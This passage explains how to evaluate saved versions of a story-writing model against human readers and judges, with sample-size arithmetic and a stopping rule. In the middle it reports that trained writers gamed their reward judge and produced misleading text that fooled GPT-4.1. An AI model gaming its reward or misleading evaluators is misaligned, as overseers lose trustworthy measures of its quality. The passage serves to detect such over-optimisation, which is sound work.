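Suppose a team trains a model to write short stories for 600 steps and saves a copy after 100, 300 and 600 steps. It could check the three versions like this:

1. Each version writes a story for the same 300 new prompts, with a target length.
2. For each prompt, a program pairs the early story with the middle one and the middle story with the late one. It sets aside pairs whose lengths differ by more than 15%.
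3. Readers from the intended audience choose the better story in each remaining pair and mark any passages that bother them. They see the stories in random order and don't know which version wrote which. Each pair gets one reader.
4. The training judge and a held-out judge from another model family compare the same pairs in both orders. The held-out judge never supplies a reward or selects a version.
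5. A few readers also read ten stories in a row from each version to look for repeated openings, names and plots, which comparisons of single stories can miss.

Matching lengths prevents a version from winning just because it is longer. Without a length instruction, the models in Li and colleagues' early tests wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals. If many pairs fail the length check, the team should record that too, because it means the writer has stopped following the length target.

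The held-out judge is useful because it is practical to run on every saved copy. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on a scalar reward scored unusually well on WritingBench, but a separate reward model gave its writing low scores, which exposed the problem. A high score from a held-out judge is weaker evidence than a low one, because judges from different families still share many errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, the writers' misleading text fooled GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in their training.

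### How many comparisons it takes

With only a few comparisons, the team could easily mistake luck for a real preference. The number it needs to tell a true preference p from 50% is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a preference where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a preference that does exist. For a 60% preference, √(0.6 × 0.4) is 0.49, so n is (1.39 / 0.1)², or about 194. The number rises steeply for smaller preferences:

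| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

A test with 18 comparisons, the number in Meta's test on papers, has only about a 9% chance of detecting a 60% preference. Eighteen were enough in Meta's test only because the preference was so strong.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If three people read each pair, their answers will tend to agree, so each extra reader adds less information than a new pair would. With a correlation of 0.2 between readers, the team would need 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many judgements, or about 272 on 91 pairs instead of 194 on 194 pairs. Using three readers per pair suits a team that has plenty of readers but few texts.

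The team is also making two comparisons, early against middle and middle against late, which raises the risk of at least one false positive. Halving the permitted risk for each comparison, from 5% to 2.5%, raises the number of pairs required from 194 to about 235. If 240 of the 300 pairs pass the length check, the newer version needs at least 138 wins at this stricter threshold.

### When to stop

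The results might look like this:

| Newer version against older | Training judge | Held-out judge | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 300 against step 100 | 74% | 66% | 150 of 240 (62.5%) |
| Step 600 against step 300 | 71% | 57% | 115 of 240 (48%) |

According to the training judge, the text improves nearly as much in the second half of training as in the first. The readers see progress up to step 300 and none after it. They chose the late version in 115 of 240 comparisons, which puts the true preference for it probably between 42% and 54%, so any improvement is small. The held-out judge still prefers the late version, though by a smaller margin than before, and the team might have continued training if it had relied on that judge alone.

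A simple stopping rule is to keep the newer version only if it reaches 138 wins. Like Autoreason's rule for ties, this favours the older version when the evidence is unclear. The rule will sometimes reject a small improvement, but without it, training would continue on a score that may no longer reflect writing quality.

Between these large tests, the team can run smaller ones. When they used rubrics, Ye and Benton collected 100 fresh expert reviews every 50 steps and updated the judge if the average score had fallen by more than one standard deviation. They checked this often because over-optimisation was hard to reverse.

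If the late version fails, the team should go back to step 300 or to the original model. It can collect labels and comments on the late version's stories, use them to correct the judge, and resume training. Before releasing its chosen version, the team should compare it with the original model using new prompts and new readers, because the version readers liked best, like the judge's favourite draft, may have been chosen partly by luck.

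Someone revising a single essay can't collect 240 comparisons on it. But a service that revises many essays could test its loop on 240 of them, find the round after which readers no longer prefer the newer version, and stop revising the rest at that round.
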